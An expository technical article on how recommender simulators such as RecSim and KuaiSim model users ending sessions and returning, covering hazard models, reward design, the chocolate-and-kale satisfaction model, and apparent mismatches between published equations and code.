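# How Recommender Simulators Model Users Leaving and Coming Back

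## Sessions, departures and returns: what a simulator has to represent

A recommender system chooses which items (videos, songs, news articles, products) a service shows to each user. A recommender simulator is a program that generates reactions a person might have had to those items, such as a click, a skipped video or a decision to close the app. Researchers use simulators to train and test a recommendation policy, which is the rule for choosing items based on data about the user, before any real person sees the results.

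Records of past use cover only people's reactions to the items that the old policy showed. Live experiments can measure reactions to other items, but they take time and money, and they expose people to a policy that may still be bad. They also cannot be repeated exactly (Balog and Zhai, 2024, *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*). In a simulator, many policies can be tested on the same simulated user from the same starting point.

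A policy may do well with simulated users and badly with people, and designers differ in how far they claim their results carry over. In *RECSIM*, Ie, Hsu and colleagues (2019) present Google's simulator RecSim as a controlled setting for studying one aspect of behaviour at a time, and they do not expect anyone to deploy a policy learned in it. In *KuaiSim*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) aim for more realism by fitting parts of their simulator to logs from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app.

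### One simulated user, from request to return

Suppose a simulated user opens a video app on Monday evening. This starts a session, a continuous visit that ends when the user leaves. The app sends a request to the recommender, which returns a slate, the list of videos for that step. The recommender chooses the slate based on the user's profile and a history of recent videos and reactions.

In the loop that Zhao and colleagues describe, the simulator responds to a slate by first calculating how likely the user is to click, like, follow or mark as disliked each video. It then draws the user's reactions, called the immediate feedback, at random from those probabilities. Next, it generates a leave signal of 0 or 1. If the signal is 0, the simulator adds the slate and the reactions to the user's history, and another request follows. If it is 1, the session ends. Simulators differ a good deal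 in what ends a session. In RecSim the user can run out of time, and in KuaiSim the user runs out of patience.

Suppose a user's Monday session ends after twelve requests. The simulator then draws a return time, the gap between the last request of this session and the first request of the next. If the return time is two days, the user comes back on Wednesday with Monday's history intact. The simulator represents the absence only as this number, so nothing happens to the simulated user on Tuesday.

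Many simulators do not model whether users return. Zhao and colleagues compared four earlier simulators, including RecSim, and found that none supported the task of bringing users back sooner. A simulation that ends when the user leaves can be used to train a policy to lengthen sessions, but it provides no data on whether users come back.

Zhao and colleagues define a session as running from opening the app to exiting it, but when they prepare the Kuaishou logs, they treat each calendar day as one session. Someone who watches in the morning and again that evening is therefore counted as having one session, and the shortest possible return time is one day.

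### Leaving, returning and quitting

We can infer little from the end of a session alone. People close an app because the videos were dull, because they have seen what they came for, or because the doorbell rang (an example from Ie and colleagues). A short session also doesn't imply a long absence. One person may open the app six times a day for three minutes, while another may watch for two hours every Sunday. Lengthening sessions and shortening return times are therefore different goals, and a policy could improve one while worsening the other.

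Companies often summarise returns as retention, the share of users who come back within a stated period, usually the next day. Churn means leaving the service for good, or for so long that the company counts the user as lost. Churn from a paid subscription is clear because the customer cancels or fails to renew. A free service gets no such sign, as Kapoor (2014) explains in *Models of Dynamic User Preferences and their Applications to Recommendation and Retention*. Researchers have instead used substitutes, such as a long period of inactivity or a sharp drop in use, and their results are sensitive to which one they choose. Kapoor predicts return times only up to 60 days, reasoning that by then a user is already a target for efforts to win people back.

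When a study ends, some users are away. If a user has been gone for nine days, the analyst knows only that the return time exceeds nine days. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Discarding censored observations would make users look quicker to return than they are, because long absences are the most likely to be unfinished when the study ends. *A Recurrent Neural Network Survival Model* (2018) therefore sorts users into returning and non-returning relative to a fixed prediction window, so a "non-returning" user may well return after the window closes.

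### Rewards that arrive late

Most policies trained in these simulators use reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns by acting and observing the results. The state is the information the recommender has when it makes a choice. The action is that choice, such as a slate. The reward is a number that the policy is trained to maximize, or to minimize if lower values are better, as with return time. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, so with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value.

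*DRN* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which presents a news recommender, gives an example of why future clicks should count. A reader called Mike is about equally likely to click on a thunderstorm alert and on a story about the basketball player Kobe Bryant. Once he has read the alert, he needs no more news about the storm, but the basketball story will probably lead him to read others. A recommender should therefore choose the basketball story if it counts later clicks, though it would have little reason to prefer either story if it counted only the next one.

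Return time is much harder to work with than Mike's later clicks, which come soon and each belong to a particular article. Our Monday user made twelve requests. If each slate held six videos, as at Kuaishou, that makes 72 videos and a single return time. The third video may have been the main reason the user came back, or none of the 72 may have made any difference. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) compares this to the game of Go, where the link between the final result and the individual moves is also unclear. Return time is noisier than Go, however, because it varies between weekdays and weekends and responds to events in the news, and because very active users come back quickly more or less whatever they see. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Xu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) reports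 the same obstacle at Google, where revisits are sparse and only weakly connected to any single recommendation.

The delay is a separate problem. Cai and colleagues note that the reward arrives hours or days after the choices it concerns. By then the policy may have changed, so it learns from the consequences of choices it would no longer make. A simulator removes the wait because it can sample a two-day absence instantly, but the learning algorithm must still divide credit for one return time among 72 videos.

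### The hazard and the geometric distribution

To model return times, researchers borrow from survival analysis, the branch of statistics concerned with how long it takes for an event to happen. Let T be the day on which a user returns, counting the day after the session as day 1. The hazard on day t is the chance of returning on that day given no return so far:

hazard(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

The simplest assumption is that the hazard is the same number p every day. To return on day d, the user must then stay away for d − 1 days, each with probability 1 − p, and come back on the next:

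P(T = d) = (1 − p)^(d−1) p

This is the geometric distribution. Its mean is the sum of the chances that the user is still away after 0 days, 1 day, 2 days and so on, which is 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p.

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns on day 1 | 50% | 10% |
| Returns on day 2 | 25% | 9% |
| Returns on day 3 | 12.5% | 8.1% |
| Still away after day 10 | 0.1% | 34.9% |
| Mean return time | 2 days | 10 days |

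The same increase in the daily return probability p shortens the mean return time more when p is low. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 shortens the mean by a third of a day, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 shortens it by five days. So if a policy's score is the average return time across users, that 0.1 gain improves the score fifteen times as much when it comes from the infrequent visitor.

The geometric distribution also involves two strong assumptions about users. First, it is memoryless, so a user who has been away for three weeks is exactly as likely to return tomorrow as one who left today. Second, no user leaves for good, because as long as p is above zero, each user eventually returns with probability 1.

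Zhao and colleagues find that return times in the Kuaishou data follow a geometric pattern, but Kapoor finds that in listening records from the music site Last.fm, the hazard drops steeply the longer people stay away. However, a falling hazard in a group need not mean a falling hazard for any individual. In a group split equally between users with p = 0.5 and users with p = 0.1, the hazard is 30% on day 1. By day 5 most of the frequent visitors have returned, and the hazard among those still away is about 13%, although no user's p has changed. Kapoor's model adjusts for how often people visited in the past, which should remove some of this effect, though probably not all of it.

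### From predicting returns to seeking them

Work on return time in this literature began with prediction. Kapoor, Sun and colleagues (2014), in *A hazard based approach to user return time prediction*, wanted to help services identify users who were unlikely to come back soon. Their model multiplies a baseline hazard, which can take any shape over time, by exp(β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + …), where each X describes the user or the last visit and each β is a weight learned from data. On later Last.fm visits not used to train the model, its typical error was 8.45 days, compared with 9.15 days for the best competing method. This error is still large, given that most users came back within a week.

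In the Last.fm results that Kapoor reports, one more visiting day per active week multiplies the hazard of returning by about 1.27. A hundred more songs on the last visit multiply it by only about 1.14, and the share of songs skipped has no statistically significant effect. How regularly people had visited in the past was therefore a better guide to their return than how the last visit went. This does not show that they returned out of habit, since people who like a service also visit it regularly. It does show that past visits can help predict return time without any measure of how good the last session was.

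Wu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Returning is Believing*, let expected returns influence what the system recommends. Their method weighs immediate clicks against expected future clicks and the need to try uncertain items to learn about them. They proved that the method's regret, the number of clicks lost compared with the best possible policy, grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss shrinks towards zero. A recommender that ignores return behaviour cannot avoid a steady loss per round. The goal is to maximise total clicks, and returning users matter because they click again.

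Zheng and colleagues include returning in the reward. Their news recommender keeps an activeness score for each reader, which decays at a constant hazard, rises by 0.32 at each return and is capped at 1. The reward is the click plus 0.05 times this score. In a live test, adding the score to an otherwise identical system lowered the click rate from 1.11% to 0.89%, although a fuller version with a better way of trying out new items reached 1.13%. They report live results for clicks and diversity, but not for how soon readers came back. Five years later, Cai and colleagues at Kuaishou made minimising return time the objective.

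### Satisfaction and habit

Apart from revenue, the usual reason given for wanting users to return sooner is that quick returns are a sign of satisfaction. Zheng and colleagues treat them as evidence of how satisfied a reader is, and Cai and colleagues write that retention reflects user satisfaction. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019) goes further and counts the desire to open a feed repeatedly as part of satisfaction, which leaves little room to ask whether returning users are satisfied.

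In the ordinary sense, satisfaction is how worthwhile a person would judge their use of the system to be on reflection. Habit is a tendency to return that builds up through past use and persists whether or not that use is satisfying. A simulator contains neither. At most it contains a satisfaction score, which its designers compute from a formula and which may or may not track actual satisfaction.

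Satisfaction and habit often both bring people back. For example, someone might stop at the same bakery every morning on the way to work because the bread is good and the detour is by now automatic. Either reason would be enough to bring the customer back tomorrow, and the till would record the same purchase either way.

Habit can keep people consuming something even when its quality drops and they like it less. In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) gave cinema-goers fresh or stale popcorn. People with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate as much of the stale as of the fresh, and how much they liked it made little difference. They ate regardless of freshness only when they were in a cinema, where they had formed the habit.

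*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) describes how likes, shares and watch time are easy for services to record but a poor guide to what the use was worth to the person. Return times have the same problem. A satisfied user and a habitual one may both come back with probability p = 0.5, in which case their return times have the same distribution, and a longer log will not separate them. Separating them requires changing how good the content is and seeing whether p changes, much as Neal and colleagues did with the quality of the popcorn.

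## RecSim: a time budget that good content uses up more slowly

RecSim, which Google released in 2019, is a kit for building recommender simulators. A researcher specifies a user model, which holds each user's traits and the rules for how those traits change, and an item model, which generates the videos, songs or articles on offer. A choice model determines what the user picks from a slate of recommendations. RecSim came with several ready-made environments. In one, a session ends when the user's time budget runs out, and good items use up the budget more slowly than bad ones. In another, good items raise the user's satisfaction score, but every session has the same length.

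At each request, RecSim generates a pool of candidate items, and the recommender picks a slate from it using the user traits that the designer has made visible. The choice model generates the user's choice from all the traits, including the hidden ones, and the user model then updates those traits to reflect what the user consumed. The session ends when the user reaches an end state the designer has defined, or when the session reaches a maximum length.

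Ie, Hsu and colleagues call these deliberately narrow environments stylized. They included them mainly as illustrations and do not advocate using them as benchmarks, except for researchers studying the specific effect an environment contains. A good score in a RecSim environment is therefore evidence only that an algorithm can cope with that effect. A company could also build what it had noticed about its users into a stylized model and share the model with academics without revealing user data or business practices.

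### The time budget

In *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) used the environment with the time budget to test SlateQ, their method for learning which slates to show. Each item belongs to one of 20 topics and lasts 4 units of time. Its quality represents how attractive the average user would find it regardless of topic. Fourteen topics are poor, with average qualities spread evenly between −3 and 0, and six are good, with averages between 0 and 3. Individual items vary around their topic's average.

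Each user starts with a random level of interest in each topic, from −1 (none at all) to 1 (full interest). Users can see an item's topic before they choose, but they discover its quality only by consuming it. The satisfaction score for a consumed item is

S = (1 − α) × interest + α × quality

where α sets how much quality counts relative to interest. In the experiments α is 1, so interest drops out and S is simply the item's quality. Interest still affects what people pick, but it has no effect on how satisfied they are afterwards, and two users with opposite tastes get the same satisfaction score from the same video.

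A session starts with a budget of 200 units. A request at which the user clicks nothing costs 0.5 units. A consumed item costs its length, 4 units, minus a bonus b that depends on the satisfaction score:

b = (0.9/3.4) × 4 × S

Each item therefore reduces the time budget by about 4 − 1.06 × quality. Items of negative quality have a negative bonus, so they reduce the budget by more than their length. The table shows how many items fit into a session if they all have the same quality and the user clicks at every request.

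| Quality of each item | Budget used per item | Items in the session |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 | 243 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 106 |
| 0 | 4 | 50 |
| −2 | 6.12 | 33 |
| −3 | 7.18 | 28 |

The same improvement in quality lengthens a session much more when quality is already high. Raising quality from −3 to −2 adds about five items, and raising it from 2 to 3 adds about 137.

The budget works more like a stock of willingness to stay than a fixed amount of viewing time. A user who gets only items of quality 3 consumes about 970 units of content on a budget of 200. This makes the budget similar to the patience counter in KuaiSim. Since a session ends only when the budget runs out, a single terrible video shortens the session but can't make a user leave by itself.

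The recommender cannot observe the budget, but it can observe the user's interests and the quality of every candidate item, which Ie, Jain and colleagues assumed for simplicity. A real service would have to infer quality from imperfect signals such as clicks and watch time. The simulation leaves out the problem of learning what satisfies people and tests only whether an algorithm can plan when given users' interests and the quality of each item.

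### Changing what users are interested in

Consuming an item also changes the user's interest in its topic. If that interest is x, it moves by

0.3 × (1 − |x|) × |x|

and the move is upward with probability (1 + x)/2 and otherwise downward. Take a user whose interest in cookery is 0.5. After a cookery video it rises to 0.575 with probability 75%, or falls to 0.425 with probability 25%, an average gain of about 0.04. If the interest had been −0.5, the odds would be the other way round, and the video would probably put the user off cookery a little more. (The formula in the paper has a minus sign that, taken literally, would tend to wear down the interests users already have. Ie, Jain and colleagues describe the change as an absolute amount and expect positive interests to grow, so the version here drops the sign.)

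Tastes therefore tend to reinforce themselves. Since initial interests are random, a typical new user likes about seven of the poor topics and three of the good ones. A recommender that picks the items most likely to be clicked will often serve the poor topics, and each viewing will tend to strengthen the user's taste for them. A far-sighted recommender can instead fill the slate with good topics that the user already likes somewhat. It may lose a few clicks at first, but the items the user does consume use up less of the time budget and make the user more likely to choose good topics later in the session.

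Such steering is easy to approve of in this environment, because quality is the same for everyone and known to the recommender. On a real service, the same training would favour shifting people's interests toward whatever keeps them there longest. That would be good for users only to the extent that staying longer reflects quality, which the budget formula guarantees only in the simulation.

### How SlateQ values a slate

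SlateQ builds on Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. Q-learning estimates each available action's Q-value, which is the total future reward if the recommender takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. The number of actions quickly becomes unmanageable with slates, since even 20 kinds of item allow 1,140 different slates of three.

Ie, Jain and colleagues get around this by learning a value for each item and computing the value of a slate from those. They assume that the user consumes at most one item from a slate, and that the items the user ignores have no effect on the user. The value of a slate is then the average of its items' values, weighted by how likely the user is to choose each one:

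value of slate = (v₁Q₁ + v₂Q₂ + …) / (v₀ + v₁ + v₂ + …)

Here Qᵢ is the long-term value of item i if the user consumes it, vᵢ is the item's appeal, and v₀ is the appeal of choosing nothing. In the example below, choosing nothing has a value of zero.

An example from their paper shows how an appealing item can lower a slate's value. Choosing nothing has appeal 1. Item a has appeal 2 and value 0.8, while two identical items, b₁ and b₂, have appeal 1 and value 1. A slate of a and b₁ is worth (1.6 + 1)/4 = 0.65. A slate of b₁ and b₂ is worth slightly more, 2/3, because item a draws clicks away from a more valuable item. Ranking items by appeal times value would put item a first and miss the best slate, and so would adding the most helpful item at each step. Ie, Jain and colleagues show that an exact method can find the best slate in reasonable computing time, and they tested all three methods.

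### What the simulation found

In the experiments by Ie, Jain and colleagues, the recommender picked three items from ten random candidates at each request. The researchers evaluated each trained policy on 5,000 simulated users. They call the total reward over a session the "return", a standard reinforcement learning term that does not refer to users coming back.

| Policy | Average total reward | Average quality |
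|---|---|---|
| Random slates | 159.2 | −0.593 |
| Short-sighted | 166.3 | −0.543 |
| SARSA, simplest version | 168.4 | −0.491 |
| Best Q-learning variant | 174.6 | −0.306 |

SARSA is related to Q-learning but estimates the value of continuing with the current policy, so it improves the policy one step at a time. The best Q-learning variant built slates with the exact method both during and after training. It earned 5% more reward than the short-sighted policy, and its gain over random slates was more than twice the short-sighted policy's gain.

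Even the best policy delivered items of below-zero quality on average, because most topics are poor and the recommender can choose from only ten random candidates. If all topics are equally common, the average item has a quality of −0.6, almost exactly what random slates achieved. Putting the average qualities into the budget formula, and again ignoring requests without a click, gives about 43 items per session for random slates and 46 for the best policy. The policies in the experiment therefore covered only a tiny part of the range in the earlier table, where the formula gives 28 to 243 items.

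The short-sighted policy and the far-sighted one seem to have gained in different ways. If the reward counts units of content consumed, 4 for each item, which fits the figures well, then each session would have spent budget on roughly 32 requests without a click with random slates, 20 with the short-sighted policy and 23 with the best one. On this reading, the short-sighted policy did better than random mainly because people clicked more often. With the best policy, they clicked slightly less often than with the short-sighted one, but the quality of the content more than made up for it.

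Another comparison supports the idea that quality alone is not enough, because the reward also depends on getting people to click. Ie, Jain and colleagues trained a conventional version of Q-learning that treats each possible slate as a separate action. It delivered better items than the simplest SARSA policy (an average quality of −0.507 against −0.534) but earned less reward (164.2 against 170.7). They attribute this to a poor trade-off between quality and users' interests.

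It is less clear how much of the gain came from changing users' interests. A policy can also raise average quality without changing interests, just by choosing better items, and the averages do not separate the two effects. Testing the policy in a version of the environment with fixed interests would separate them.

The size of the gain also depended on how users choose. In another experiment, simulated users scanned the slate from the top and were less likely to inspect each successive item, although SlateQ still modeled them as comparing the whole slate at once. The best variant again came first, but its lead over the short-sighted policy fell from 5% to 2.4%. This is reassuring about the method, but the size of the gain is harder to trust when a fairly modest change to one assumption about users roughly halved it.

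### The test on YouTube

Ie, Jain and colleagues also tested SlateQ on YouTube's homepage for three weeks, using the simplest SARSA version. A small share of users got recommendations ranked by predicted long-term engagement. The comparison group kept YouTube's existing system, which ranked by predicted immediate engagement. Both systems used the same inputs and network design, so the difference in results should come from the change of objective.

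The long-term version consistently produced sessions with more engagement time over the three weeks. The difference was statistically significant, though Ie, Jain and colleagues give its size only in a chart. About 95% of the engagement came from the top three positions in the slate.

Unlike the simulation, the live system counted engagement across visits, up to a fixed number of days. It discounted by elapsed time. If two visits are t₂ − t₁ apart, engagement on the second counts for

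γ^((t₂ − t₁)/c)

as much as engagement on the first, where c sets the time scale. To take illustrative values, with γ = 0.9 and c equal to one day, a video watched tomorrow counts 90% and one watched a week from now counts 48%. This gives the policy some reason to bring people back, and to bring them back soon. But a visit is worth only what the person watches during it, so the return itself earns nothing.

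The live test shows that SlateQ can run on a service with around a billion users and raise engagement time more than a well-tuned system does. It does not test the time budget, because the YouTube system learned from real users' logs, not simulated users. The extra engagement time also does not show that people were more satisfied, because the link between longer sessions and better items is built into the simulation and may not hold on YouTube.

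### Chocolate and kale

Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019) studied a slower kind of harm in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*. They call content "chocolate" if it gets a strong reaction now but makes people less engaged in the long run, and their examples include manipulative, provocative and distracting content. "Kale" gets a weaker reaction but improves engagement over time.

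The model keeps a running total p of what the user has consumed, in which older items gradually fade:

after kale: p ← βp + 1

after chocolate: p ← βp − 1

The satisfaction score s is an S-shaped function of this total, which keeps it between 0 and 1:

s = 1/(1 + e^(−τp))

Engagement with an item is random, with mean s × μ, where μ is larger for chocolate than for kale. In the main experiment, β is 0.9, τ is 0.25, and μ is 8 for chocolate and 2 for kale, so chocolate gets four times as much engagement on average at any given level of satisfaction. The next table shows the long-run results with these values when the recommender repeats a fixed pattern.

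| Pattern | Average satisfaction score | Average engagement per item |
|---|---|---|
| Only chocolate | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Only kale | 0.92 | 1.85 |
| Alternating | 0.50 | 2.60 |
| Two kale, then one chocolate | 0.70 | 2.86 |

A diet of only chocolate is the worst of the four, but the harm takes time to appear. If a user has had only kale for a long time and the recommender switches to only chocolate, engagement jumps from 1.85 to 7.4. It does not fall below 1.85 until the user has had 13 chocolate items in a row, so a short test of the switch would show higher engagement.

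The last two columns also show that maximizing engagement does not maximize satisfaction, even when engagement depends directly on satisfaction. The pattern with the most engagement has a satisfaction score of 0.70, well below the 0.92 that kale alone would give. Satisfaction is useful to the recommender in this model because it multiplies engagement. Once satisfaction is high, the recommender can increase engagement by recommending some chocolate, even though this lowers satisfaction. Mladenov and colleagues find the same in the optimal policy, which recommends kale when satisfaction is low and chocolate when it is above a certain level.

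The model does not include habit. Past use affects users only through the mix of chocolate and kale they have consumed, and a user who has had a lot of chocolate becomes less engaged with everything. The model would not fit the habitual cinema-goers who ate stale popcorn as readily as fresh.

### Why repeating a recommendation helps

A recommender in this environment has trouble learning that kale is worth recommending. One item barely changes the satisfaction score, so the Q-values of chocolate and kale are close. The recommender also has only a noisy estimate of satisfaction. When Mladenov and colleagues added noise to the estimate, the Q-values became practically indistinguishable at all but the highest levels of satisfaction, and the policies were very poor. They expect the problem to be worse on real services, where the effects of a policy may build up over tens of thousands of recommendations.

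Their remedy is to make the recommender commit. Suppose the better of two actions is worth A more than the other and will remain the better one for the next k steps. If the recommender has to repeat whatever it picks k times, picking the right action costs it nothing, since it would have repeated that action anyway. Picking the wrong one now costs about A at every step. The gap between the two choices grows to roughly

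A × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(k−1)) = A × (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and k = 5, this is about 4.9 times the original gap, so errors in estimating satisfaction are less likely to hide it. Mladenov and colleagues call such a gap an "advantage" and the general technique "advantage amplification".

The drawback is that the recommender reacts more slowly when the best action changes. They prove that the resulting loss is at most 2kL/(1 − γ), where L is the most that an action's optimal Q-value can change from one step to the next. For the same γ and k, this bound is 1,000 × L, so it is useful only when satisfaction changes very slowly, which is the case they had in mind.

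Ie, Hsu and colleagues trained ten policies for each setting, with 30,000 recommendations per training run. When γ was 0.99, making the recommender repeat each choice three or five times improved performance, at best almost doubling it. A gentler alternative, penalizing the recommender whenever it switches, brought smaller gains, and too high a penalty made the policy worse than having none. They suspect that repetition also helps because the training data then contain long runs of kale and long runs of chocolate, which make the effects of each easier to see. They report that repetition brought the policies almost level with what a recommender could achieve if it observed satisfaction perfectly.

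This is relevant to the problem of dividing credit for one return time among 72 videos. A recommender may be able to detect the effect of a consistent run of similar videos even if the effect of a single video is too small to detect. But the evidence comes from a model with one hidden number and two kinds of content, and Mladenov and colleagues list tests on real-world domains as future work.

### A reversed sign in the tutorial

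The original model has no sessions, only one long stream of recommendations. RecSim's *Developing an Environment* (2019), a tutorial that builds a version of chocolate and kale in code, adds them. It gives each item a kaleness k between 0 (pure chocolate) and 1 (pure kale), and the running total becomes

p ← βp + 2(k − ½) + noise

Pure kale adds 1 and pure chocolate subtracts 1, as in the original. A user picks an item from the slate with probability proportional to e^(1−k), so chocolate gets more clicks.

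The tutorial's code does not match these equations. It subtracts 2(k − ½) where the text adds it, so kale lowers satisfaction. It also swaps the engagement levels, giving kale the strong response meant for chocolate. These two mistakes would only swap the labels, with 1 standing for chocolate and 0 for kale, if the click rule were reversed too. The click rule is correct, however, so users in the code prefer to click on items that engage them less and raise their satisfaction. This removes much of the temptation the scenario is supposed to contain.

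The equations in the text are almost certainly the intended ones. Mladenov and colleagues add 1 for kale and subtract 1 for chocolate, and Ie, Hsu and colleagues also put kale at the 1 end of the scale and describe it as increasing satisfaction. Anyone who builds on the tutorial should correct both lines of code. Researchers still reuse the scenario. *FedSlate* (2024), for example, evaluates a new recommendation algorithm in a RecSim version of chocolate and kale.

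### When the session ends

Sessions in the tutorial have a time budget, but it falls by one for each item the user clicks, whatever the item is, so every session lasts for the same number of clicks. A user who clicks only chocolate items becomes steadily less satisfied and less engaged but still stays to the end. In the SlateQ environment, bad items do shorten the session, but satisfaction is scored separately for each item, and the user has no overall opinion of the service that could improve or worsen over time.

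In both environments, users never return after a session ends. RecSim simulates one user at a time and samples a new one at the start of each episode. In the tutorial, the new user has the same fixed traits as the last one but a random starting level of satisfaction. How satisfied users are when they leave therefore doesn't affect anything later. A recommender that could tell the session was nearly over would do best to finish with a run of chocolate, because the simulation doesn't count harm that comes after the last item.

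Researchers could already simulate users returning when RecSim appeared. Earlier in 2019, *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* described a simulation in which a satisfaction score determines whether users skip an item, whether they leave and when they revisit. Leaving and revisiting depend on all the items a user has seen. Ie, Hsu and colleagues mention visit frequency as a trait that a designer could give to users, but none of the environments they describe uses it to make users return.

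Later additions to RecSim do not seem to have changed this. In the notes that accompany the code, Google Research (2019) lists support for simulating several users at once, added in December 2019, but nothing about users returning. As of February 2025, the code had last changed in January 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. KuaiSim has a built-in rule for returns. A researcher could add one to RecSim, with the user's history and satisfaction carried over from one session to the next, but would have to decide what makes people come back.

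## KuaiSim: a patience counter and a daily chance of return

KuaiSim simulates immediate feedback, leaving and returning with three separate modules, which Zhao and colleagues set out in Algorithm 1. A patience counter called temper determines when a user leaves. To determine how soon the user returns, the simulator adds an estimate of how active the user is, the reward from the last slate and a constant, and treats the sum as the probability that the user returns the next day. Zhao and colleagues trained the feedback module on reactions recorded in the Kuaishou logs. The leaving and returning modules consist mostly of rules and constants that they chose, so these modules depend much less on the logs.

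### Predicting reactions

The logs come from KuaiRand, a public dataset collected while Kuaishou's recommender occasionally replaced one video in a user's list with another picked at random from a pool of 7,583. These 1,186,059 random insertions show how people react to videos that the recommender would not have chosen.

KuaiRand includes only users who saw at least ten of these random videos, which cut the sample from more than 200,000 people to 27,285. Every list had the same chance of having a random video inserted, so heavy users were more likely to reach ten. Most of the remaining users have the activity label "full active", and nearly all had registered at least two years earlier. People who visit rarely or were about to quit are the most likely to be missing, which makes the data awkward for modeling returns, though it may not matter much for modeling clicks.

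The first five lines of Algorithm 1 generate the user's reactions to a slate. A Transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences, condenses the user's profile and recent history into a list of numbers. The simulator joins this list to the profile to form the user's state, and a second network turns the state into a set of weights w. Each video then gets a score for each type of reaction:

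score = w · video − ρ × (similarity to the other videos in the slate)

The first term is high when the video's features match what this user tends to react to. The second lowers the chance of a positive reaction when the slate is repetitive, so a user who sees six cookery videos is less likely to click on any one of them than if the other five were about something else. The result is labelled a likelihood in Algorithm 1, but a score like this can take any value, so a working version must also convert it into a probability.

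Zhao and colleagues trained this module to predict what real users did with the videos they saw. They start each simulated user with a real person's profile and history, whereas Virtual-Taobao, an earlier simulator of online shopping, generates its customers with a second model. Starting from real data removes one source of error, but the influence of that data fades quickly. The version of KuaiRand they used has about 1.44 million interactions from 27,077 users, an average of 53 per user. A simulated session of 15 requests with five videos each, the smallest slate they tried, adds 75 more. By the end of the first session, most of a typical user's history consists of reactions the simulator generated, and any errors in them affect its later predictions.

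### A reward made of clicks and watching

Line 6 turns the reactions into the immediate reward. According to Zhao and colleagues' appendix, a video earns 1 point for each of six positive signals (a click, a long view, a like, a comment, a follow and a forward) and loses 1 point if the user marks it as disliked. They give the reward's range as −1 to 6, so a slate's reward must be the average over its videos rather than the sum. They use this reward as KuaiSim's measure of how satisfied the user is with the slate.

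The six positive signals overlap a great deal, so they are a narrower measure than their number suggests. The appendix reports that 72% of clicked videos in the logs also got a long view, 3.4% got a like, and well under 1% got each of the other three signals. The average clicked video therefore earns about 1.76 points, about 98% of which come from the click and the long view.

The single negative signal, a dislike, has very little influence. The same figures imply roughly one dislike for every 900 clicks. Positive signals also often offset the dislikes that do occur, since people had clicked on 45% of the disliked videos and watched 25% of them at length. A disliked video scores about −0.27 on average, only slightly below the 0 for a video that the user ignores. A video that someone clicks on, watches for a long time and then dislikes scores +1, the same as one that someone clicks on and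 abandons.

So the reward is close to a count of clicks and long views. If someone spends an evening watching videos and later regrets it, the satisfaction score is as high as if they had spent the evening well.

It is not certain which reward KuaiSim's experiments used. *Value Function Decomposition in Markov Recommendation Process* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), co-written by two of KuaiSim's designers, says it follows KuaiSim in giving 1 for a click and −0.2 for a missing click. Under that reward, ignoring a video lowers the slate's score, and no slate can score above 1. The choice of reward matters most in the return module, which uses the reward directly to calculate a probability.

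### Which way patience runs

Temper starts at the maximum length of a session, for which Zhao and colleagues tried values from 5 to 30 requests. Lines 7 and 8 of Algorithm 1 then read:

temper ← temper − reward

leave if temper ≤ threshold

The appendix sets the threshold at 1. Taken literally, the first line is backwards. A well-liked slate with a reward of 6 uses up patience fastest, an ignored slate uses up none, and a slate of disliked videos makes the user more patient. Yet the accompanying text assumes that less satisfying recommendations make people lose their temper faster. *UOEP* (2024), which trains policies against a similar counter, also says that temper falls quickly when recommendations are poor.

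For KuaiSim's whole-session benchmark, Zhao and colleagues trained four reinforcement learning methods (A2C, TD3, DDPG and HAC) to maximize reward over one session. They measured each method's average reward per request and its depth, the number of requests before the user left.

| Method | Average reward | Depth | Depth if each request costs 2 − reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 0.595 | 14.02 | 14.0 |
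| TD3 | 0.648 | 14.63 | 14.5 |
| DDPG | 0.684 | 14.89 | 14.9 |
| HAC | 0.690 | 14.98 | 15.0 |

Methods with higher rewards had longer sessions. The printed rule would produce the opposite pattern, with hardly any difference in session length between methods. If temper starts at 20 and falls by 0.69 per request, it takes 28 requests to reach the threshold, so a typical session would run to the maximum of 20 requests whichever method chose the videos.

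The last column comes from a rule that does fit. Suppose temper starts at 20 and each request lowers it by 2 minus the reward. With A2C, each request lowers temper by 1.405 on average, so temper takes 13.5 requests to fall by 19. Users leave only after a whole number of requests, which makes the average session about half a request longer, or 14.0. The same calculation comes within about 0.1 of a request of all thirteen session lengths that Zhao and colleagues report across three sets of whole-session experiments. It is a reconstruction from published averages, but the close fit makes it likely that the experiments used this rule or a very similar one.

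The next table shows how much the choice of rule matters when temper starts at 20, a session is limited to 20 requests and every slate earns the same reward.

| Reward from every slate | Requests, printed rule | Requests, reconstructed rule |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 20 (maximum) | 7 |
| 0 | 20 (maximum) | 10 |
| 0.69 | 20 (maximum) | 15 |
| 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 (maximum) |
| 6 | 4 | 20 (maximum) |

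Under the reconstructed rule, temper works much like RecSim's time budget. Even a user who dislikes everything stays for seven requests. All users start with the same temper, and it falls at the same rate unless they react differently to the videos, even if one usually watches for five minutes and another all evening. The rule doesn't model users leaving because they were interrupted or because they have seen enough.

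Depth therefore also adds almost no information beyond the average reward. In real life, a policy could increase clicks while shortening visits, for example by showing videos that are hard to resist but quickly become tiresome. This cannot happen in KuaiSim, because the simulator makes users with a higher reward stay longer. Zhao and colleagues report that HAC came first on both measures, but these are in effect the same result.

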